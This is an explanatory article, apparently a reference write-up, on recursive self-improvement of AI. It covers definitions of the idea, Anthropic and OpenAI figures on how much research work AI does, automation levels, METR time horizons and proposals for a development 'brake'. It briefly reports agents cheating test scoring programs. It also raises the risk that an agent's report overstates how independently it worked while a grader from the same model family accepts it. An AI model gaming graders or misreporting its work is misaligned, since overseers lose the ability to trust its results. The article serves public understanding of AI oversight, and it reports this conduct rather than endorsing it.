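# Recursive self-improvement of AI: what it means, the evidence for it, and why it is proposed as a trigger for slowing AI development

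## What recursive self-improvement is and how the call for a brake arose

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system autonomously designs and develops a more capable successor, which can then do the same. In "full" RSI, humans do none of the work. The idea goes back to the 1960s, but for most of the time since then it was a subject for theorists. By 2025, several leading AI companies had listed the automation of AI research in their safety policies as a risk to watch. A wider public argument began in June 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic also argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. In this debate, a *brake* is any arrangement for slowing or pausing frontier AI development, by one company or by many together. A *trigger*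 is the stated condition that activates a brake or a stronger safeguard.

Whether AI development needs a brake depends a good deal on which parts of the work AI has taken over, so this section describes that work first.

### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains the most capable AI models. The core of each model is a neural network, a huge collection of numbers called weights that together turn input text into output text. Engineers write a program that starts with random weights and adjusts them in tiny steps until the network is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous set of documents. The program runs for weeks or months on thousands of chips, some of which break during training, and much of the engineering work is keeping it running and the chips busy.

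A network that only predicts text makes a poor assistant, so a second stage of training follows. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. A grader (a piece of software or another model) scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. People have to choose the tasks and write the graders. They also have to choose the layout of the network, the mix of data, and the rule for adjusting the weights, along with its many settings. Theory gives little guidance on these choices, so researchers mostly test a change by training small models with and without it, comparing the results, and hoping that what helped at small scale still helps at large scale.

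Engineers then evaluate the model with sets of test problems and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. They equip the finished model with a *harness*, which consists of instructions, tools, memory and rules for when to stop. The harness turns a model that answers questions into an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps by running code and using tools, with little or no human help.

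Training runs and experiments both use computing power, or compute. There is never enough for every idea, so somebody has to decide what to try next.

In *When AI builds itself*, the Anthropic essay of 4 June 2026 that started the present argument, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide this work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, picking the next idea). Together, these make up AI research and development, or AI R&D. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, divides it further into more than sixty tasks in six categories, which the website Envisioning gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

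### From Good's argument to Anthropic's definition

The classic statement of the idea is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

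The first half of this is nearly true by definition, since a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines. The second half, the explosion, also requires that each new improvement not be too much harder than the last, which Good simply assumes. He also expected that building the first ultraintelligent machine would take a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and devoted much of the paper to a theory of how the brain holds meaning and memory. Developers built today's models without such a theory.

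Good's machine has to be better than people at *everything*, which is much more than the argument requires. A system could be hopeless at diplomacy and still be excellent at AI R&D. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, used the term "seed AI" for a less demanding starting point, a program that may begin well short of human ability but can understand and rewrite its own design, so that each rewrite makes it better at rewriting. In a later paper, Yudkowsky quoted Good's paragraph and described the process as "cognitive reinvestment", in which a mind uses its intellectual gains to make more intelligence. He treated the rate of growth as the open question.

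A seed AI edits itself, whereas Anthropic's definition describes a system that can design and develop its own *successor* with full autonomy. The old model stays unchanged and does the work of the research staff, and a new training run produces the new model. A training run takes time and a great deal of compute, and between generations people can test the new model and decide whether to put it to work. They might have no such opportunity with a program that rewrote itself while running.

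Recent technical writing mostly uses the term in the broader sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a process that may involve a whole research system of agents, people, automated evaluators and machines, without any single AI having to rewrite itself. A footnote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that "self" means only that the process refers back to itself and has no philosophical significance.

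The definitions also differ on human help, and this difference causes more confusion than the other one. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some leading companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement as RSI, while others reserve the term for AI that works toward model improvement fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, which is RSI in the looser sense. Nobody has announced RSI in the stricter sense. A company can truthfully report "signs of RSI" in the looser sense, and readers may think it means the stricter one.

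The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is trying to draw this line for policy purposes. In August 2026 it announced a project on RSI, in partnership with the Future of Life Institute and with a grant of $875,000 (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the project's director, Krystal Jackson, asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI, and which *configurations* call for stronger safeguards. Configurations seem the right unit to assess, because the same model may be harmless as a coding assistant and alarming as the unsupervised manager of a training run. The project also includes "self-modifying" systems, so it covers Yudkowsky's picture of RSI as well as Anthropic's.

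To most people, "recursive self-improvement" suggests compounding gains as well as autonomy. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three levels proposed by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Self-modification changes a system's code without necessarily making it better, as when a virus disguises itself. Weak RSI improves performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. Strong RSI improves the ability to improve, and according to the paper, no deployed system has convincingly reached this level. Autonomy and compounding can occur separately. A system could improve itself without people and level off after a few rounds, while gains could compound for years in a process that still involves many people. A rising share of AI labour in a company's research is therefore evidence of autonomy, but by itself only weak evidence of compounding.

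### One turn of the loop

Suppose a developer chooses, from many possible goals, to make its next model better at finding faults in large programs. The proposal is to plant faults in working open-source programs and train the model to find and repair them. To implement it, an engineer or an AI agent writes the code that plants the faults and the grader that scores the repairs. The test compares two small training runs, one with the new tasks and one without.

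If the model trained on the new tasks scores higher, somebody still has to judge the result. The model may have learned to find faults, or it may have learned to recognize how planted faults look. The gain may also vanish in a model a hundred times larger. If the result is judged to be good, the company adds the change, along with many others, to the recipe for its next big training run and trains the new model.

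The loop becomes recursive when that new model is used in the next round. Because it is better at finding faults, it gets experiment code working sooner, so the next proposal can be tested sooner. An improvement that helps with none of the steps, such as writing nicer poems, makes a better product but doesn't speed up the loop.

Anthropic says Claude already does much of the middle of this sequence. People supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified research experiment. Favaro and Clark report that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals. They compare this to an engineering career, where a newcomer fixes a broken export button, a more experienced colleague finds out why the network slows down under load, and the most senior people decide what to build next quarter. The senior people have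 what is called *research taste*, which is judgment about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing or trusting.

A loop with one human step left in it can still run much faster than before, but that step limits its speed. If five steps take minutes and the sixth waits three days for a person, each cycle still takes about three days. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has already run into the problem because its staff could not review code as fast as Claude produced it. Automating the last human step would leave compute as the main limit, which is why "closing the loop" matters more than automating any one of the earlier steps.

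### What an AI system can change

AI can most obviously improve training code. Faster code produces the same model with less compute, or allows more experiments in a week. *From AGI to ASI* lists other targets, including network architectures, the optimizers that adjust a model's weights, chip designs and manufacturing processes. AI can also write training data, set the tasks and grade the results. It can rearrange how many agents work together and which agents specialise in what. The same paper treats this as a separate route to improvement that doesn't require a better design for the individual model.

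These changes take effect at different speeds. A new chip design has to be manufactured and a new training recipe requires a training run, but an edit to the harness takes effect immediately. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls harness editing the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because the harness consists of ordinary text and code that the agent can open and alter. An agent that does this is a modest version of the seed AI, since it rewrites its instructions and tools but not its weights.

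Many changes described as self-improvement do not last. An agent that corrects a draft but retains nothing from doing so has improved only that draft. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this local improvement and separates it from persistent adaptation, where the change carries over into later work. It reserves the term "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses a broader definition of RSI, under which the system must take part in modifying itself, keep the modification, and use the revised version in the next round. By that standard, an agent that saves a useful script and later uses it to write a better one has carried out RSI on a small scale.

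### Why each automated step needs a grader

When an engineer reviews a proposed change, the engineer decides whether to keep it. Without the engineer, something else has to make that decision, or changes will accumulate without tending to improve anything. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, treat every improvement loop as a bet that some signal can replace human judgment. They rank these signals from formal verifiers such as proof checkers, which come with a guarantee, down to a model's evaluation of its own work. In the survey, the systems with stronger signals are the ones that demonstrably improved.

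The weak end of that ranking has a poor record. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding by Huang and co-workers that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. In another study in the survey, nine models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions were more fluent, but fidelity to the original improved by a smaller amount and less consistently. Each model also shifted the text toward its own style. A model that grades itself tends to reward what it would have written anyway, and if the next model trains on those grades, it learns the same preference.

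Most steps in the loop above have a usable signal. For example, code runs or crashes, and a training run finishes with a measurable score. It is harder to judge whether the score means what it seems to mean, and there may be no signal at all for choosing the goal. Chen and colleagues split the problem of choosing the goal into two parts. One is verification, which better graders could make easier. The other is deciding what deserves evaluation, and their ranking of signals does not help with that.

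Nearly all the work in the survey keeps people involved, typically to audit outcomes and control deployment while an automatic signal does the scoring. Systems that validate and apply their own changes are rare, and systems that also rewrite their own standard of what counts as better are the rarest. The survey is limited because a single annotator classified the papers, and three quarters of them date from 2026, too recent for anyone to know which will last. It also covers only published work, and the most advanced self-improvement loops are probably inside companies that publish selectively.

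### The automation levels

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published on 17 June 2026, offered a scale for measuring how far AI R&D work has moved from people to machines. O\*NET is the database that economists use to break about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Its tasks are far too coarse for this purpose. The first one listed for computer research scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything they do. Epoch AI therefore wrote its own task list and rated each task from 0 to 5.

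In September 2026 Anthropic adopted the scale for an index of its own R&D, labelling the levels AL0 to AL5, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The definitions in the table follow Epoch AI's rubric. Most of the examples come from or build on Favaro and Clark's essay, and their placement is an interpretation of the rubric, since neither Epoch AI nor Anthropic rated these cases.

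| Level | What AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | An engineer in 2021 writes training code with no model to consult |
| AL1 | Marginal help with lookups, brainstorming or polishing | A researcher asks a chatbot to tidy the write-up of a result |
| AL2 | Assists: real speed-ups on parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | A chatbot produces a short piece of code, and the engineer pastes it into an editor and checks it |
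| AL3 | Collaborates: large chunks of work under close direction | An agent writes whole files for a new evaluation, and the engineer makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Leads: most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | An engineer points Claude at a fault that is crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude finds the debugging setting responsible and confirms a fix |
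| AL5 | Works autonomously, with little or no human involvement | Hypothetical: agents notice a failing training run, repair it and restart it, and nobody has to ask or approve |

At AL4, humans make the request at the start of a task and give approval at the end. The loop lacks a good automatic signal at both points, so the step from AL4 to AL5 may be harder than the earlier steps. As of August 2026, Anthropic had found none of its measured R&D work at AL5, according to IT之家's account of the index.

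The levels apply to individual tasks, so a task at AL5 is a long way from RSI. A company could fully automate the monitoring of training runs and still depend on people for every decision about what to train. Full RSI would require every necessary task to be at AL5 with no human involvement, although the rubric also allows "little". Nobody is sure which tasks are necessary. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise the key takeaways, which human researchers need but AI systems may not. It also concedes that its ratings are quite subjective, and that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which its list of tasks would miss.

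### From an "option to pause" to a "brake pedal"

Calls to pause AI are older than this dispute. In March 2023, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among those who signed an open letter calling on laboratories to pause large-scale AI development. No pause followed and investment went up, according to Stuff, a South African technology site. The letter concerned large-scale development in general, whereas RSI is a specific event that could serve as a trigger. An international group of scientists had proposed it as a red line before Anthropic published its essay.

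Several public statements on RSI appeared in the six months before the essay. In December 2025, an OpenAI post described RSI as potentially dangerous if researchers did not share information about it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) reported from an expert workshop that AI systems were increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies, and that some observers took this as a sign that full automation was coming. In May, Anthropic co-founder Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

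The June essay is more careful than readers might expect from that number. On full self-improvement, Favaro and Clark write: "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable." They add that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. They describe three futures. In the first, the trend stalls, which they think is unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people still set directions and judge results, and they think the evidence points to this one. The third is full RSI, which they call plausible.

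Their request is correspondingly modest. They write that it would be good for the world to have "the option to slow or ...", so that social institutions and alignment research could keep up. (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its developers intend.) Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause itself if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The proposal is to create the option now and perhaps use it later. Some of the coverage missed this distinction. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that the company was "urging an industrywide pause".

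The phrase "brake pedal" comes from Clark's television interviews, not from the essay. Quartz (2026) reported that on CNN on the evening of 4 June, Clark compared the moment to driving a car: "all I have is a gas pedal. I don't have a brake pedal". On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Clark said the AI industry had a gas pedal and no brake, according to *We need to stop AI developing without humans, says Anthropic co-founder*, by Faisal Islam and Kali Hays. In its 5 June report on the BBC interview, Euronews (2026) quoted Clark as adding that Anthropic wanted "to do some of the work to build that pedal".

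A CNN wire story by Chris Isidore then linked the phrase to Anthropic. It opened with the company warning the industry that it needed to build a "brake pedal" and cited the essay in the next paragraph, so a reader could easily take the words for the essay's own. The metaphor is a fair paraphrase of "option", since a driver can have a brake without pressing it. But it makes the proposal sound simpler than it is, because a car has one driver, while the proposal needs several rival companies in several countries to brake at the same time and check on one another.

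Favaro and Clark say so, and add that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They do not specify these themselves. For its article *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, *Scientific American* asked Anthropic how such a brake would work, but the company did not respond.

By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking AI developers to coordinate on the pace of frontier development. Anthropic noted in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its figures would probably shift if they did. Several other heads of AI companies had joined the call for a slowdown the weekend before.

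## Company records: how much code and research work AI does

The best-known figure in Anthropic's June essay is the share of lines added to the company's codebase that it could attribute to Claude. That share was more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

The count covers only *merged* code. An engineer or an agent normally works on a separate copy of the software, proposes a change, and merges it into the shared version once it has passed tests and review. A lot of code is never merged, such as a script that a researcher uses only to plot the results of one experiment. Anthropic's leaders include such scripts and other experimental code when they say in public that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code.

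The 80% figure probably understates how much of the typing Claude does compared with people. Anthropic's system for tracing lines to Claude misses some of them, and the remaining 20% also includes code that other software generates automatically.

The figure is much harder to interpret as a measure of who does the work. A line counts as Claude's whether the engineer dictated the design and corrected three drafts (AL3 on the automation scale) or wrote one sentence and left the rest to Claude (AL4). The figure also leaves out drafts the engineer threw away and time spent debating whether to build the software.

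Comparable figures from other developers are cruder. On an earnings call in October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. That figure is old and covers all of Google's products, so it is weak evidence about AI R&D. For software more broadly, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, a site that stores much of the world's software. This figure counts commits rather than lines of code and leaves out other companies' agents, but Anthropic's reliance on AI to write code is clearly unusual.

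### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also counts how much code each engineer merges. The daily figure stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as agents began to work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The essay's introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which can't be quite the same thing, since 2025 was already a year of growth.)

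Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity but not quality. Its research staff estimate their own gain at about fourfold, but that estimate also has problems.

In October 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explained why the gap might be large. It guessed that even if AI writes 90% of the code, engineers probably become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce lots of code of very low value. Such code can still pass review, because review only keeps out code that isn't worth the effort of merging, and when code takes almost no effort to write, much more of it meets that standard.

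Anthropic's best example is from April 2026, when Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Customers presumably noticed the drop in errors, but no manager would have assigned an engineer to such tedious work for four years, so the fixes should not be counted as four years of progress.

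The company also has some evidence on quality, from using a Claude model to judge its staff's Claude Code sessions. A session counts as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier.

The success rate could overstate Claude's ability in several ways. An engineer who doesn't notice a mistake doesn't correct it, so the session looks like a success. Engineers also learn which tasks to hand over to Claude. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term. But effects like these are unlikely to produce a fifty-point rise on their own, and staff have also been correcting Claude and taking over from it less often for a year.

 

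Whether other engineers can read and build on Claude's code is more a matter of opinion. Many at Anthropic thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by June 2026, though not everyone there agrees.

### Why a share of code is not a share of progress

Suppose all of this is right, and coding at a frontier developer now takes a tenth of the time it used to. AI research doesn't become ten times faster, because researchers also do other things. Amdahl's law gives the size of the gain. Let p be the share of total working time that coding took before the change, and let s be the factor by which coding got faster. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, everything except coding still takes 1 − p, and coding now takes p/s. So:

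overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes 40% of the time on a project and becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of its original time, which makes it about 1.56 times as fast overall. Even instantaneous coding would raise this only to 1.67, because the other 60% of the work would still take the same amount of time.

| Coding's share of the time before | Coding 2× faster | Coding 10× faster | Coding instantaneous |
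|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11× | 1.22× | 1.25× |
| 40% | 1.25× | 1.56× | 1.67× |
| 60% | 1.43× | 2.17× | 2.50× |
| 80% | 1.67× | 3.57× | 5.00× |

Anthropic's 80% is the share of lines that Claude writes now, whereas p is the share of time that coding used to take, so the 80% can't be used to pick a row. If a company's researchers had only ever spent a fifth of their time coding, it would be in the top row even if Claude wrote every line. The eightfold rise in code per engineer isn't s either, because it measures the amount of code produced rather than how long a given piece of work took.

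The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but they may not. A researcher who needs a week to code an experiment thinks hard about which one to run, but if coding takes an hour, the researcher can try ten variants and skip some of that thinking. The gain can then be larger than the table shows.

Anthropic argues for a large effect on the grounds that most progress between big new ideas comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude is good at this work. Those big ideas, such as the Transformer architecture that today's models use, arrive years apart. Even if Claude never develops research taste, the company argues, people who choose directions while Claude does the rest can each steer far more work than before.

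This seems right, but it leaves out the time experiments take to run. Writing the code faster doesn't shorten a training run that occupies a thousand chips for a week. If compute is already the main constraint, faster coding mostly lengthens the queue for chips. Similarly, Anthropic reports that its staff now come up with ideas for far more projects and tools than the company can pursue.

### Review as the new bottleneck

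The 80% figure also matters because engineers move from writing code to reading it as Claude writes more of it. One Anthropic employee said in the June essay that they had not written any code themselves for about five months.

Writing code faster does not by itself make reviewing it faster. An engineer who spent one hour of an eight-hour day reviewing colleagues' changes in 2024 would need the whole day if everyone merged eight times as much code and the pace of review stayed the same. Anthropic's reviewers already cannot keep up. The company can respond by merging less code, reviewing it less carefully, or handing some of the review to AI.

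Anthropic has chosen to hand some of its code review to Claude, which now automatically checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past code changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, because very good engineers had missed those bugs, but about two thirds would still have reached users. The result also may not carry over to code that Claude writes, since a model that overlooks a certain kind of flaw when writing code may well overlook it again when reviewing it.

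For ordinary software this is a quality problem, but at a frontier developer some of the code awaiting review trains the next model, grades its work or monitors its behaviour. An engineer who approves changes without properly reading them has in practice moved the task from AL4 to AL5 (full autonomy), and a count of merged lines would not show this.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which measures how people and AI divide model-development work. According to IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how Anthropic carries out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

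By August, AI led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so roughly two thirds was at AL3, where the AI does large chunks of the work and a person directs it closely. This breakdown is less dramatic than "Claude writes 80% of the code", but it probably describes the company better.

Some of the steep rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may come from the way the scale works. Suppose an agent needed five corrections on a typical task in February and two in August, and a grader draws the line between "collaborates" and "leads" at three. Even though the agent improved steadily, all of those tasks would move to "leads" at once. The same effect could later make progress look stalled if many tasks stay just below AL5 for a long time.

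Anthropic used one Claude model to describe work that Claude had helped with, and another to rate it. This avoids having an instance grade its own description, but models with similar training are likely to make similar mistakes. If an agent's report makes its work sound more independent than it was, a grader from the same family may accept the report.

The records are another source of error, because the levels depend on how much people contributed and much of that is never written down. If a researcher spends a morning working out what to try and then types two sentences to Claude, the logs show only the two sentences. This would push the ratings up. It would distort the trend less than the level, provided that the grader and the records stay the same from one measurement to the next.

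To check Claude's ratings, outsiders could rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing how Claude rated them. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, give them access to internal data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and have them monitor metrics such as this one.

### OpenAI's count of agent workdays

OpenAI measured working time rather than lines of code. *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reported that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the staff's total working time, so the ratio more than tripled over the summer.

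An agent workday is eight hours of an agent running, so one agent running around the clock completes three a day. A research organisation could reach about 3.1 if each person had one agent running around the clock, or ran four agents at once for a little over six hours. OpenAI says that a growing number of its researchers run four or more at a time.

OpenAI's figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much research they produced. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the company has not shown that 3.1 times the running time yields 3.1 times the scientific output. Fortune (2026) nevertheless wrote that the agents produced more than three days of "research output" for every day that human researchers worked. An agent can finish in ten minutes what takes a person a day, or spend a night pursuing a bad idea, so the ratio could understate or overstate the work done.

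The spending figures have the same limitation, though they do show how much researchers' habits have changed. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and the people who build infrastructure. The figures use the prices an outside customer would pay, so OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year, about the salary of a junior colleague.

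OpenAI also sorted the text that its agents produced by type of work, using Epoch AI's task list. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing. Technical help and monitoring training runs also grew noticeably, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text. This is consistent with people choosing the goals, but the amount of text is a poor measure of planning because a decision to drop a line of research takes one sentence, while the code to pursue it takes thousands of lines.

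OpenAI's researchers have long used an internal channel to ask other teams for technical support, and the number of questions there has been falling. Several teams that held office hours to help with broken experiments saw fewer people turn up, and one team stopped holding them. This decline suggests that agents solve many of the problems that used to hold experiments up. It may be better evidence than other company records, because nobody sets out to improve a number like this and no AI model grades it.

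On 7 August, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed (training in which a grader scores the model's attempts) fell by 59.2%. But researchers shifted to other models, whose use of computing power rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the drop. A restriction on one model can therefore leave a company's total research effort almost unchanged, so anyone designing a brake on AI development has to decide how the freed computing power may be used.

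### The "research intern" goal

In the same report, OpenAI said it had reached a goal from the previous autumn. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted on a 2025 livestream that AI systems could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028.

OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that works under human direction and can handle clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The strength of the claim depends on how much direction the definition allows. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. This doesn't refute the claim, since human interns need help too, but agents that often need help within a single day's work are still some way from working alone for several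 days.

The success rates also cover only some of the tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Tasks with a clear outcome, such as fixing a crash, are also the ones where an agent can most easily tell whether it has succeeded. Vague questions, such as why one model behaves differently from another, are a large part of research and are more likely to be excluded.

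Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI set this goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result. This makes the announcement weak evidence for anyone outside the company, though not necessarily false. For outsiders to check such a goal, it would have to specify the tasks and the permitted amount of help in advance.

The same complaint could be made about OpenAI's 2028 goal, which the company describes as an automated AI researcher that works *under human supervision* to advance deep learning and alignment. A system could meet that description without reaching full RSI, which OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach safely.

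### What the November figures added

On 18 November, OpenAI published a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), this one subtitled "The jagged frontier". Agent use had kept growing. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put top researchers' bills at up to $23,000 a day, although "top researchers" may be a smaller group than the top tenth in the August figures.

How often agents finish a job without help is more informative than the size of the bill. On delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate of unassisted success rose from 23% to 46%. If a researcher delegates a three-hour task, spends half an hour writing the request and checking the result, and has to do the whole task by hand when the agent fails, delegating saves about 11 minutes on average at the 23% success rate and about 53 minutes at 46%.

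At a 23% success rate, the task takes 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours on average, hardly better than not using the agent. At 46%, it takes about 2.1 hours, so the researcher works 1.4 times as fast. The agent has gone from a curiosity to a real help, even though it still fails more often than it succeeds. (This is a pessimistic case, since a failed attempt often contains something useful.)

Results varied widely around the average. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). On the same assumptions, a researcher would get through the checks about 2.7 times as fast but the inference coding only 1.1 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, if a project needs both kinds of work, the checks soon take up hardly any of the time and the inference coding takes up most of it.

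Coding is the weak spot even though models can write most of a company's code, because they can still fail at the hardest parts. Complex inference code has to be fast and correct across many chips at once, while an agent watching a training run mostly has to notice that a number has gone wrong.

### From activity to discovery

All of these records measure use and delegation, not whether the companies make discoveries faster. They establish that researchers at both companies now hand agents a large and rising share of their work. The different measures agree well enough that an error in any one of them would hardly affect this conclusion.

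OpenAI's count of experiments is the closest either comes to answering that question with activity data. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, and it had risen along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But the company's compute also grew a great deal over that period, and researchers with more chips run more experiments with or without agents. To separate the effect of agents from that of compute, OpenAI would have to compare researchers who had the same compute but different access to agents. Even that comparison would not measure how useful the experiments were.

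OpenAI describes the purpose of its research as getting improvements into its core models, which suggests a better measure of progress than lines of code or experiments. A company could count the improvements that passed testing and went into a major training run, and estimate how much compute each one saved. If agents were speeding up discovery, the total savings should rise faster than growth in the company's compute and staff would explain. The November report lists lines of code and experiments under "outputs", but these are steps toward an output. Only one item under that heading, a capability index, measures the models themselves.

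Companies have good commercial reasons not to publish a list of their best improvements, since rivals could copy them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined AI's contribution to research at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

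Outsiders often have only the company's own summary to go on. METR (2026) complained about this in May, when it reviewed the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the rigour of the analysis and how Anthropic had summarised its evidence. It also noted that the argument overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it.

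The figures that companies do publish also serve as advertising. Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex, and saying that its own engineers use a coding tool for nearly everything is about the best endorsement a company can give it. Investors may also like the suggestion that a lead in AI will compound. The less flattering numbers, such as OpenAI's 75% failure rate on complex inference code, deserve more weight because neither company had a commercial reason to exaggerate them.

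## Tests and experiments: how well AI does AI research

Company records don't separate a model's ability from the habits of the people who use it. A test gives every model the same task and grader, which makes models much easier to compare. But test designers need tasks with a clear score, and much research has none.

Current models match or beat skilled researchers at many AI R&D tasks when people fix the goal and a program can score the result. Agents still do badly when they have to decide which ideas deserve effort and when to give one up, though researchers have run far fewer tests of this kind and disagree about how to interpret the results.

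### How METR measures a time horizon

METR runs the best-known tests with fixed goals. They measure a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one.

METR first pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates for tasks without reliable times. Next it runs the model in a harness six times on every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program, and correct those scores.

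Finally, METR fits a curve. If a task takes a person time t, the curve puts the model's chance of success at:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since t = h gives a success rate of one half, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with h = 12 hours and b = 1 would succeed on 20% of 48-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 80% of three-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is three hours.

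The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than the person would. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can differ greatly from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent only on the rest. This is more useful than an even chance on every task, because engineers can learn which jobs to hand over.

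The human times are also for people new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the project would probably need less time.

### From seven months to four

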